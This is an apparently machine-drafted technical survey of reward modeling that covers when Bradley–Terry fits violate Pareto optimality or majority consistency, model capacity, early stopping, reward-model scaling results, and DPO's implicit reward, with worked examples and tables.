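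Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect set of weights, and that correcting them is enough to establish the theorem. The error appears to be in the weights for the majority, which the proof gives as (1, 1). With those weights, F′ would score −0.05, so the majority would prefer F and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. The weights (1, 4) in the table produce the required ranking.

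### A limited budget for the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using a simpler example with only one rater. The reward model's weight vector must have length one, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the other.

Three responses, G, H and K, have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater's weights are (0.5, 1), so G scores 0.5, K scores 0.05 and H scores 0. The feature differences between G and the other two responses lie almost entirely along the first feature and have a length of about one, while the difference between K and H has a length of only 0.14. With a fixed budget for the weights, the log loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on the first feature. The fitted weights are (0.998, 0.055), which put K 0.094 below H even though the rater prefers K.

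The rater's own weights, rescaled to length one, rank all three responses correctly, but they have a higher loss than the fitted weights because they separate G from the other two by less. If the limit on length rises above about 4.3, the fit ranks K above H. By then the comparisons with G contribute so little loss that fitting the comparison between K and H better reduces the total more. With no limit, the loss can approach zero only if every pair is in the right order.

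Disagreement between raters has a similar effect even without a limit on the weights. If a third of the raters prefer E to D, the log loss starts to rise once D's lead exceeds ln 2 = 0.69. When the disputed comparisons span the feature space, every large set of weights makes an overconfident prediction about some disputed pair. In the six-response example, this limits the length of the fitted weights to 0.43. The long, disputed comparisons then determine the direction of the weights, and the short, unanimous one has little effect.

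With two features and no explicit limit, a fitted reward needs at least four responses to contradict a unanimous preference. With three responses that don't lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any set of score differences, so the model is effectively unrestricted. Hollender and Kraiczy note that any finite optimum under the log loss then satisfies Pareto optimality. They show that adding one near-copy of a response is enough to violate Pareto optimality.

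### More expressive rewards

A reward more flexible than a linear one can still violate unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can fail even when the reward can be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree.

Their example again has two features. Two thirds of the raters care only about the first feature, and the rest care only about the second. In all but one of the pairs, the response with more of the first feature has less of the second, so the two groups disagree. In the remaining pair, one response is slightly better on both features and everyone prefers it. The researchers place the responses so that a simple reward, minus the sum of the two features, gives the disputed ones their best possible scores. Each gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second, so the responses the majority prefers have a lower sum and therefore a higher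 reward. There are also enough responses that no other polynomial of the permitted degree produces the same scores. The fitted polynomial must therefore stay close to minus the sum, which is lower for the response everyone prefers.

For a polynomial of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10.

A similar argument covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the features or zero, whichever is larger. For any number of hidden units from two up, Pareto optimality can fail under some finite bound on the parameters. The construction needs 27 responses for a network with two hidden units and about 1.5 million for one with 100.

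These theorems fix the model class and then choose responses for which the fitted reward contradicts a unanimous preference. A large enough network could fit any one of these examples, but a new example could be built on which that network fails too. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size on top of frozen features. Even if the conjecture is true, the constructions place every response carefully, so they are poor evidence of how often a large network would contradict its raters on ordinary data.

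### Comparisons spread evenly over all directions

The other way to restore Pareto optimality without giving up loss minimisation is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and assume that the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and point uniformly in all directions. If at least two raters' weights point in different directions, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses that nobody compared. The theorem covers convex losses that never decrease, have a lower bound and slope upwards at zero, such as the log loss.

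The proof relies on symmetry. For fitted weights of a given length, each rater's share of the loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and the rater's own, and a smaller angle gives a lower loss. Suppose the fitted weights contradicted a unanimous preference. Rotating them far enough towards the feature difference for that preference, without changing their length, would reduce their angle to every rater's weights. This would lower every rater's share of the loss, so the original weights could not have been optimal.

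When a linear reward minimizes the log loss, the average of x σ(θ·x) equals the average of xp, where x is a feature difference, θ the fitted weights and p the share of raters who prefer that difference. By symmetry, the first average points in the direction of θ. Each rater contributes a vector of the same length to the second average, in the direction of their own weights. The fitted weights therefore point in the direction of the average of the raters' weights, after rescaling each rater's to length one. If all the raters prefer one response to another, the fitted reward ranks it higher too. If the raters' weights had equal lengths before rescaling, the fitted reward also ranks responses by mean utility.

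The same result shows why majority consistency still fails. Suppose 55% of raters care only about the first feature and 45% only about the second. The fitted weights are proportional to (0.55, 0.45). A change that raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 1.5 pleases the majority but lowers the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. Majority consistency would require giving the 45% no weight, then giving the other group no weight if a few raters changed sides and reversed the majority. A compromise that shifts gradually seems preferable in most applications.

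Both conditions on the data matter. Even with uniform directions, Pareto optimality can fail if the length of a comparison depends on its direction. Hollender and Kraiczy construct such a case with two groups of raters who want nearly opposite things. Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss, which does not change any linear rater's preferences. Making the directions uniform is harder and may require new comparisons as well as reweighting, because ordinary responses are unlikely to differ equally across several hundred directions. The researchers leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

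### Rules that enforce the axioms

A developer could also impose the axioms directly instead of relying on the loss to satisfy them. An obvious first step is to take a majority vote on each pair and train on the results. Ge and colleagues show that, for linear rewards, this ensures majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No rule that depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality in this setting.

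The proof uses one response whose four features all equal 0.2 and eight responses that each have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the rest zero. A majority prefers the first response to each of the others. But no linear reward can rank it first, because a fifth of the sum of four weights is always less than the largest of their absolute values. The rule must therefore rank another response above it. Whichever response that is, there is a set of five raters with exactly the same majority preferences who all prefer the first response to it. The rule cannot avoid the violation, because the majority votes don't show which preferences are unanimous.

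A reward fitted by minimising ranking mistakes directly can also contradict a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues show this for the linear Kemeny rule, which chooses the weights that disagree with the fewest individual preferences. The rule satisfies majority consistency, but it breaks Pareto optimality in their example with 20 responses and six raters. The convex loss is therefore not the only cause of such failures.

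The paper's solution is a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which fills the ranking from the top. For each position, the rule considers the remaining responses that some linear reward could place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. It picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. Checking whether such a reward exists is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The rule satisfies both axioms, and in the six-response example it returns the majority's ranking.

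The rule has practical drawbacks for training a reward model. It requires the majority preference for every pair of responses and whether that preference is unanimous, so the developer must collect or infer many judgements of the same pair. It treats a 51% majority like a 99% majority. It produces only a ranking, which does not determine the size of the reward differences. It also assumes that some linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences, and if none does, the rule cannot fill the first position in the ranking.

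Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding slack to the linear reward:

reward of response c = weighted sum of its features + slack of c.

The slack is a separate adjustment for each response. The basic program chooses weights and slacks that minimize the total absolute slack while making every unanimous and majority preference hold by at least a margin η. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the program first drops enough majority preferences to break every cycle, but it never drops a unanimous preference. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise the program could satisfy the margins by scaling the weights up.

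The total slack measures how badly the features fit the preferences. In the earlier example with feature values 0, 1 and 3 and target rewards 0, 6 and 1 for a, b and c, most raters prefer b to c and c to a. With η = 1, the smallest total slack is 5/3, all of it on b, and the reward has a slope of 1/3. The slack acts like an extra feature that only b has. A positive total doesn't prove that a linear reward is impossible, because the margin may be too large. Nasipuri and colleagues give a separate test: no linear reward fits if some combination of the preferred feature differences, with non-negative weights not all zero, sums to zero. Here b's feature value is 1 above a's and 2 below c's, so twice the first difference plus the second is zero.

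A response outside the data has no slack term, so only the linear part of the reward can score it. In the example, the linear part has a positive slope and still ranks c above b. The researchers address this with a second program that adds a penalty whenever the linear part alone falls short of the margin on a pair. This penalty is a hinge loss on the majority preferences, so the program is closer to ordinary training than it first appears. Although the full reward satisfies both axioms, the linear part that scores new responses may not.

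Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Their main test used 500 questions and 768 features from a frozen text-embedding model. The second program's linear part reversed 1.39% of unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley–Terry reward. They report this as a 16.12% reduction, by which they mean percentage points. In further tests, they compressed the features to fewer dimensions.

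| Features | All preferences reversed, Bradley–Terry | All preferences reversed, second program | Unanimous preferences reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous preferences reversed, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |

The main result needs several qualifications. The researchers describe no separate test set, and 768 weights can fit much of a dataset of 500 questions with four statements each. They also trained the program on the majority preferences they used to judge it, but trained the Bradley–Terry reward on individual choices. They limited the Bradley–Terry weights to the same range as the program's and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 steps, so this baseline may not have reached its lowest loss.

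With fewer features, the overall advantage shrinks and the Bradley–Terry reward reverses fewer unanimous preferences than the program does. The program probably reverses more because it gives a three-to-two majority the same weight as a unanimous vote of five. When the two scores in a pair are equal, the gradient of the log loss is five times as large for a unanimous pair as for a three-to-two pair with the same feature difference. A developer who cares mainly about unanimous preferences would do better to weight them more heavily in either method.

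### How often to expect such reversals

Unanimity is rare in a large group. If each rater independently prefers the better response 95% of the time, five raters all agree on it 77% of the time, but 100 raters do so only 0.6% of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept that unanimity is unlikely in practice, but consider the axiom worth studying because a method that violates it ignores the strongest consensus raters could express.

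The failure does not require unanimity. If only 95% of raters preferred F′ to F in the six-response example, that pair would pull the fit less strongly towards the correct order, so the fit would still reverse it. In practice, the failure could therefore occur whenever raters strongly agree about a small or uncommon feature difference but disagree about the larger differences in the data. A brief safety warning might be such a small difference if most comparisons depend on length or tone.

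Unanimity is more common when there are few raters. Hollender and Kraiczy apply their results to methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares responses according to written principles. Each principle then counts as a rater. With three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better than another on all of them. If the reward model contradicted this unanimous preference, it would give the higher reward to the response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

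The deliberation data give a rough idea of how often a real linear model reverses a unanimous preference. The percentages Nasipuri and colleagues report imply that all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the majority preferences. With all 768 features, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed about one in 45 of these. Most of those reversals were avoidable, because the second program found linear weights that reversed only one in 227. With 150 features, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed about one in 12, but many of those reversals may have been unavoidable, since the program did no better. In a smaller test with 100 questions and 25 features, the figure was about one in seven.

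Five people who agree may not represent everyone, and these rates are only for linear rewards on frozen features. A network trained end to end may well make fewer such mistakes, because it can adjust its features to separate pairs that a frozen embedding places close together. We can't tell from the theorems or the data whether it does.

The fitted scores are also a poor guide to which pairs had a consensus. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted similar reward differences for disputed pairs and for pairs with high agreement, even after training on every annotator's label. Finding a reversed consensus therefore requires several people's judgements of the same pair.

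## Choosing how much capacity to allow

Some reversals of unanimous preferences persist in richer model classes, but extra capacity removes other errors. It also requires more computation and data. To choose a reward model's size or features, a developer has to work out how much of the excess loss a larger class could remove.

### What better features can fix

Dong and colleagues treat responses with identical features as a group, since a reward model built on those features must give them all the same score. For two groups, let p̃ be the average probability that a response from one beats a response from the other. If p is the raters' win probability for a particular pair and q is the model's prediction, then

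excess loss = average KL(p‖p̃) + average KL(p̃‖q).

The average of KL(p‖p̃) is the embedding loss, which comes from distinctions that the features discard. The average of KL(p̃‖q) is the agreement cost, which comes from fitting one score per group to the win rates between groups.

To derive the split, take all the pairs between two groups. The model has to predict the same q for each of them, and

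KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖p̃) + p ln(p̃/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p̃)/(1 − q)).

The last two terms are linear in p, so averaging them over the pairs replaces p with p̃ and gives KL(p̃‖q).

Dong and colleagues apply this to the Condorcet cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Give A the features (1, 0), B the features (0, 1) and C the features (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot tell A from C. B beats C two thirds of the time and A one third of the time, so it wins exactly half of its comparisons with the merged group. Equal scores fit that perfectly, and the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss on each pair of distinct responses is

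KL(⅔‖½) = ⅔ ln(4/3) + ⅓ ln(2/3) = 0.057.

A model with both features can tell all three responses apart, so its embedding loss is zero. But the best scores for a balanced cycle are still equal, so adding the second feature leaves the total loss at 0.057, all of it agreement cost.

The name "agreement cost" can mislead, because the term measures conflict with scalar rewards only if the model can give each group any score and training has found the best ones. In the earlier example with feature values 0, 1 and 3, every response has its own feature value, so the embedding loss is zero and the whole excess loss of 0.478 counts as agreement cost. Yet the raters follow a scalar reward perfectly, and the loss arises because the model's score must be a multiple of the feature.

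### Can extra capacity raise the loss?

Dong and colleagues argue that a reward model can have features that are too rich as well as too poor. They prove that

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²Z.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. Z is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next at least ½ + δ of the time, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair. A win rate of ½ + δ requires a reward difference of ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). Richer features reduce e but can expose cycles, which raises Z.

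They then measured both terms on synthetic preferences and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). A pretrained text-embedding model supplied the features for the real data. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

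Limited capacity alone cannot explain that minimum. If the feature sets are nested, richer features keep every distinction the poorer ones make. They therefore allow every reward the poorer ones allow, so the lowest attainable loss on the same data cannot rise as the features get richer. In the decomposition, refining the features while keeping the reward unchanged moves some of the loss from one term to the other, and refitting the reward can only lower the total. This holds for a finite dataset too. Overfitting does not explain the minimum either, because Dong and colleagues measured the real-data losses on the full datasets, with no separate test set.

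The theorem covers only rewards whose predictions are no more confident than the win rates between groups, so two evenly matched groups must have equal scores. This restriction changes with the features, so a reward allowed under coarser features may not be allowed under finer ones. For example, suppose raters prefer A to C 90% of the time but split evenly between A and B and between B and C. With features that merge A and B, the merged group beats C 70% of the time, and the best fit has an average excess loss of 0.068. Features that separate A from B reduce the loss to 0.049 without the restriction. With it, A must tie with B and B with C, so all three scores are equal and the loss rises to 0.123.

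The experiments did not impose this restriction, so their minima must come from the fitting. For explicit rewards, the researchers fitted one score per group by gradient descent, with a learning rate that started at 0.05 and decayed. They do not report checking whether the scores had converged. If the loss is an average over all pairs, a score can move by at most about 0.02 per step with four equal groups and 0.001 with 100. A run of fixed length would therefore leave a model with many groups closer to its starting point, which could make its total loss higher even though a better fit exists.

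For DPO, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit reward within each group. Richer features undo this averaging but don't refit the reward. Suppose raters split evenly between two responses whose implicit rewards differ by 2. Putting the responses in one group gives an excess loss of zero on that pair, while separating them gives 0.434. Refitting would have given both responses the same reward.

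The lower bound does not establish an interior minimum. In the two-thirds cycle, if both responses in a pair are drawn independently, a third of the pairs contain the same response twice, and the excess loss averages 0.038 with either one feature or both. The bound, however, falls from 0.037 with one feature to 0.012 with both. Dong and colleagues also derive a version in which a limit based on e replaces Z. Its coefficient on e is 2 − 3ℓ²/(2δ²), which is at most −22 because ℓ is at least 4δ. This version therefore rises as features improve, but the loss can still fall while its lower bound rises.

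They also simulated ten rounds in which the reward model and the distribution of responses changed together, and the total excess loss increased. Nesting does not prevent this, because each round measures the loss on different data. They prove that if each round multiplies the previous distribution by an exponential of the reward, the process can settle only where the reward is constant on the remaining responses. A KL penalty that ties the policy to the original policy allows other outcomes, such as the slope of 0.037 at which the earlier three-response example settled.

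### Data that a reward model can order perfectly

Limited data create a different problem because the comparisons may be separable, meaning that some reward in the class orders every one of them as the rater did. If that reward is linear, scaling up its weights brings the log loss on the training data ever closer to zero, as with unanimous raters, but no finite weights minimise it.

Noisy raters can still produce separable data. If one response beats another 98.2% of the time, it has a 40% chance of winning all 50 comparisons in a set of 50. A large model can also fit each rater's choice individually in many ways. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study normally distributed features that vary in at least as many independent directions as there are training examples. Such data are almost surely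 separable, however noisy the labels are.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a test for models with a separate score for each response. The test uses a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten. If arrows lead from A to B and back, possibly through other responses, the fitted probability that A beats B is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from A to B, it is exactly 1. If they lead in neither direction, the data do not determine it. If each response appears in only one comparison, separate scores would predict every observed win with certainty and leave all other pairs undetermined.

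Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent trains a linear model on separable data, the weights grow without bound while their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. Among weight vectors of length one, the one in this direction makes the smallest lead in the training data as large as possible. Late in training, the loss on a comparison is about e^(−lead), so the comparisons with the smallest leads dominate the gradient.

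Suppose the chosen response is 2 higher on the first feature in 99% of comparisons and 1 higher on the second feature in the rest. The maximum-margin direction makes the two leads equal, so the second weight is twice the first. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, gradient descent gives these weights:

| Step size × number of steps | First weight | Second weight | Ratio of second to first |
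|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.98 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 5.29 | 4.57 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.60 | 9.21 | 1.21 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 2 |

The 99-to-1 mix affects only the speed of convergence. Reweighting the comparisons can move a finite optimum a long way, but it doesn't change the maximum-margin direction. Convergence is so slow that the reward function a developer gets depends on when training stops.

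### Penalties and early stopping

In a linear model, a penalty on squared weights limits effective capacity, the range of rewards that training can reach in practice, much as a smaller class would. Minimising the log loss plus (λ/2) times the squared length of the weights gives the same answer as minimising the log loss alone under some limit on that length. For example, if the data consist of one pair that raters always order the same way, with a feature difference of 1, a penalty with λ = 0.1 stops the weight at 1.6, which predicts the winner with a probability of 84%. Reducing λ to 0.01 gives 3.4 and 97%, and λ = 0.001 gives 5.2 and 99.5%.

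If λ stays fixed as data accumulate, the fitted reward converges to the optimum of the penalised loss, which generally differs from the restricted optimum. Shrinking λ towards zero as the dataset grows removes that difference. A developer can instead bound the scores directly, but Bong and Rinaldo object that this requires knowing in advance how far apart the true scores can be.

Early stopping has a similar effect, because weights that start at zero can move only so far in a given number of steps. Wu and colleagues compare stopping after t steps of size η with applying a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. A thousand steps of size 0.01 therefore correspond roughly to λ = 0.1. But Wu and colleagues also construct two comparisons for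 which the distance between the two solutions grows without limit as training continues.

In the same noisy setting, the population log loss of gradient descent grows without bound if training never stops. The weights keep growing in a fixed direction, some new comparisons will always go against that direction, and the loss on those comparisons increases in proportion to the weights. If training stops at the right time, the excess loss instead goes to zero as the amount of data grows. For some problems of this kind, ranking new examples well takes only polynomially many training examples with early stopping, but exponentially many for any rule that fits the whole training set perfectly. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, so in practice a developer has to choose it using held-out comparisons.

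Soudry and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain why training longer can help even while the held-out loss rises. Training longer suits a classifier, for which only the direction of the weights matters, but a reward model's scale also affects the policy.

Many developers already stop early, though they don't call it that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) both describe making a single pass through the comparisons, so the model never trains on the same one twice.

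### Approximation error and estimation error

The excess loss of a fitted reward model is the sum of its approximation error and its estimation error. Approximation error comes from the limits of the model class. Estimation error is the fitted model's population loss minus the lowest population loss in the class. More data reduces estimation error but not approximation error. Approximation error includes embedding loss and the lowest possible agreement cost. Only a class that goes beyond scalar rewards can remove the part caused by conflict among the raters.

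For a correct model with d weights and n comparisons, standard large-sample theory gives an average estimation error of about d/(2n). A new feature that lowers the approximation error by 0.001 therefore reduces the total error once there are more than about 500 comparisons. A linear head on 4,096 frozen features would have an estimation error of about 0.02 with 100,000 comparisons, which could mean a typical error as large as 0.10 in the predicted win probabilities. With the 26 million comparisons used for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the estimation error would be below 0.0001. Counting parameters makes little sense for a large pretrained network, because a short training run changes the function much less than the number of parameters would allow.

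Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for early stopping, with one term for each kind of error. The first term measures the part of the true weights that the model leaves out. The second grows with the weights that the model includes, but falls in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. With more data, training can therefore run longer and include more of the true weights. The bound also holds for a misspecified model if the restricted optimum replaces the true weights, but it then no longer guarantees accurate probabilities.

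A developer can partly tell the errors apart by comparing the training loss with the held-out loss. If the held-out loss is much higher, more data or a stronger penalty should help. If the two are close and both are high, the model may be too limited or the raters may disagree, and only repeated judgements of the same pairs can distinguish these cases. A lower loss only means that the model fits the raters' judgements more closely, including their mistakes.

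### What larger reward models gain in practice

Published measurements mostly compare separately pretrained language models, so the classes are not strictly nested and a larger model may also have had better pretraining. The clearest measurements at small sizes come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which trained four sizes of the Qwen3 language model on the same comparisons. The table shows accuracy on the PPE benchmark. One half contains answers that a program or an answer key can check, and the other contains choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

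| Parameters | Checkable answers | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 4 billion | 74.7% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 75.1% | 70.6% |

Both columns rise with model size, by 6.8 points on checkable answers and 5.3 points on human preferences. The gain on human preferences may still be larger relative to what was possible, because no model can agree with individual users more often than one that always predicts the majority's choice. If that ceiling were 80%, the increase in size would have closed 36% of the gap on human preferences, compared with 21% on checkable answers.

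Size was not the main influence, though. An 8-billion-parameter model built on a different language model, Llama 3.1, reached 83.4% and 77.3% after training on the same data. The quality of the comparisons also mattered. Adding curated pairs to an early version of the training set improved on the initial model, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of model sizes in *WorldPM*. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, using votes as preferences, and tracked the log loss on other test sets. On checkable questions, the smallest model failed to generalise, the middle one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the largest improved on every test as training continued. On tests of subjective preference, more training did not lower the loss at any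 size, and the two larger models performed about equally.

Part of the subjective result reflects a mismatch between forum voters and the people or models who labelled the tests. Larger models relied less on length and formatting, which lowered their scores when the labels favoured long answers. After an adjustment for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on two of the three subjective tests but remained slightly worse on GPT-4's labels.

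The same researchers also trained ordinary reward models on three public preference datasets. Averaging their results on the five checkable parts of PPE shows how the benefit of a tenfold increase in size varied with the data:

| Training data | Pairs | Checkable answers, 7 → 72 billion | Human preferences, 7 → 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.4% → 65.5% | 63.3% → 64.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 64.2% → 68.0% | 63.2% → 65.1% |
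| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.3% → 73.5% | 66.2% → 68.1% |

The larger model gained 1.1 points on checkable answers with the smallest dataset and 5.2 with the largest. We would expect this pattern if estimation error had been offsetting its advantage, but the datasets also differ in content and quality, so size may not fully explain it. On human preferences, the gain stayed between 1.4 and 2.0 points with every dataset.

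Larger reward models also do better in other work on checkable tasks. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that reward models for programming scored 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on a standard benchmark at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), moving to 72 billion parameters brought further gains on the harder mathematics tests. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits a power law to the validation loss of models pretrained to tell different policies' outputs apart. Model size explains 98.9% of the variation, but the formula predicts a loss that falls towards zero, so it must eventually fail wherever the correct label is uncertain. A better fit does not settle how far a policy can safely optimise the reward, because Raychev and colleagues found that this also depends on the policy's size and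 the length of training.

The evidence on whether larger reward models judge taste better is weaker than some headline results suggest. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative writing without obvious errors. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing, and the paper reports that one with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. However, the larger model's English results match those of an unrelated 7-billion-parameter model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. In Chinese, the larger model scored 51.2% and the smaller one 52.0%, but they were built on different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Among generative reward models that reasoned before choosing, increasing the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy from 56.8% to 62.5% in English and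 from 50.3% to 62.6% in Chinese.

Disagreement among people limits how accurate any of these models can be. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models whose accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on a benchmark of mostly checkable qualities. On everyday subjective requests, they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, close to the 70–80% the paper gives for agreement between human labellers. Extra capacity cannot raise accuracy past that level unless the model's input identifies whose preference it should predict.

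*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences. Its labels are consistent enough to allow near-perfect accuracy in principle, but the best model stayed below 76% in every domain, and larger models were not reliably better. The paper recommends training on individual preferences instead of relying on scale. Size may also help more in predicting the majority's choice than in predicting how large the majority is, which also affects the log loss. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested language models of 8 to 671 billion parameters and found that size helped more clearly in predicting the majority label than in predicting how far annotators disagreed. On one of its five datasets, larger models predicted the disagreement less well.

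## Rewards represented by the policy itself

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still minimises a Bradley–Terry log loss, but the scores come from the policy's own probabilities, so the policy's capacity limits which rewards can be represented.

### The implicit reward

Two-stage training fits a reward model r and then looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The formula given earlier for the best policy assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Written out, it is

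π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this formula for the reward:

r(y) = τ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ ln Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another, leaving the difference between their implicit rewards. A response's implicit reward, τ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures how far training has raised or lowered its probability. If training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, their implicit rewards differ by τ ln 4, or 1.39 when τ = 1.

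DPO substitutes the implicit reward into the usual loss. When a rater chooses response w over response l, the loss is

−ln σ(τ ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − τ ln(π(l)/π₀(l))).

Training on a pair raises the log-probability of w relative to that of l. Pairs that the implicit reward currently orders wrongly get more weight. Both log-probabilities can fall, as long as that of l falls further. The procedure needs no reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

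Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is, up to a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward of some policy. With unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution, DPO therefore converges to the same policy as two-stage training with an unrestricted reward model.

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent every distribution. The formula for π gives the best of all possible policies, and the best policy within a limited class generally does not satisfy it. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the policy class contains the formula's policy for every reward function within a given range. They call this assumption standard and note that even the derivation of the DPO loss depends on it.

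*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues for a different condition, that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy under the KL penalty makes the preferred response the more likely one. This condition can fail when the starting policy strongly favours the other response. Suppose the better response starts at 1% and the worse one at 99%, the better response has a reward 2 higher, and τ = 1. The best policy then gives the better response a probability of only 7%. An unrestricted DPO policy also ends at 7%, because that is where its implicit rewards differ by 2. The example is a good reason to worry about a strong KL penalty, and the paper adds a constraint to counter it, but the two methods still agree here. Their equivalence breaks when the policy class is limited.

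### A policy that moves away from the best response

Gopalan and colleagues derive a KL projection for DPO that weights each pair by its number of comparisons. If the policy cannot represent the target reward as an implicit reward, the policy that DPO returns depends partly on these counts.

In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have target rewards of 1, 2 and 0. All three start out equally likely. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The implicit reward is therefore proportional to (1, −1, 0), up to an additive constant. The policy can make response 1 more likely relative to response 3 only by making response 2, the best one, less likely relative to both.

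Let s = τθ, so that the implicit rewards are s, −s and 0. The fitted differences are 2s for 1 over 2, s for 1 over 3 and −s for 2 over 3, while the target differences are −1, 1 and 2. Write n₁₂, n₁₃ and n₂₃ for the comparison counts. At s = 0, the slope of the total loss is

2n₁₂(½ − σ(−1)) + n₁₃(½ − σ(1)) − n₂₃(½ − σ(2)) = 0.462n₁₂ − 0.231n₁₃ + 0.381n₂₃.

The loss is convex in s, so its minimum is at a positive s exactly when this slope is negative, that is, when

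n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃.

DPO then makes response 1 the most likely and response 2 the least likely. If raters compare 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 equally often, this happens when more than about 65% of all comparisons are between 1 and 3.

The expected target reward also falls. It equals

(e^θ + 2e^(−θ)) / (1 + e^θ + e^(−θ)),

which is 1 at the start and below 1 for every positive θ. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the raters' exact win probabilities.

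Gopalan and colleagues ran DPO on this problem with two sets of counts, and their results match the calculation with τ = 1. The table also includes AuxDPO (their modified method) and the policy that two-stage training would reach if the reward model were accurate.

| Method | Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
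| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | Either | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Two-stage, accurate reward | Any | −1.0 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

The unequal counts cause most of the problem. If developers draw both responses in every comparison from the starting policy, each pair's share of the data is proportional to the product of the two responses' starting probabilities. In this example, that would make the counts equal.

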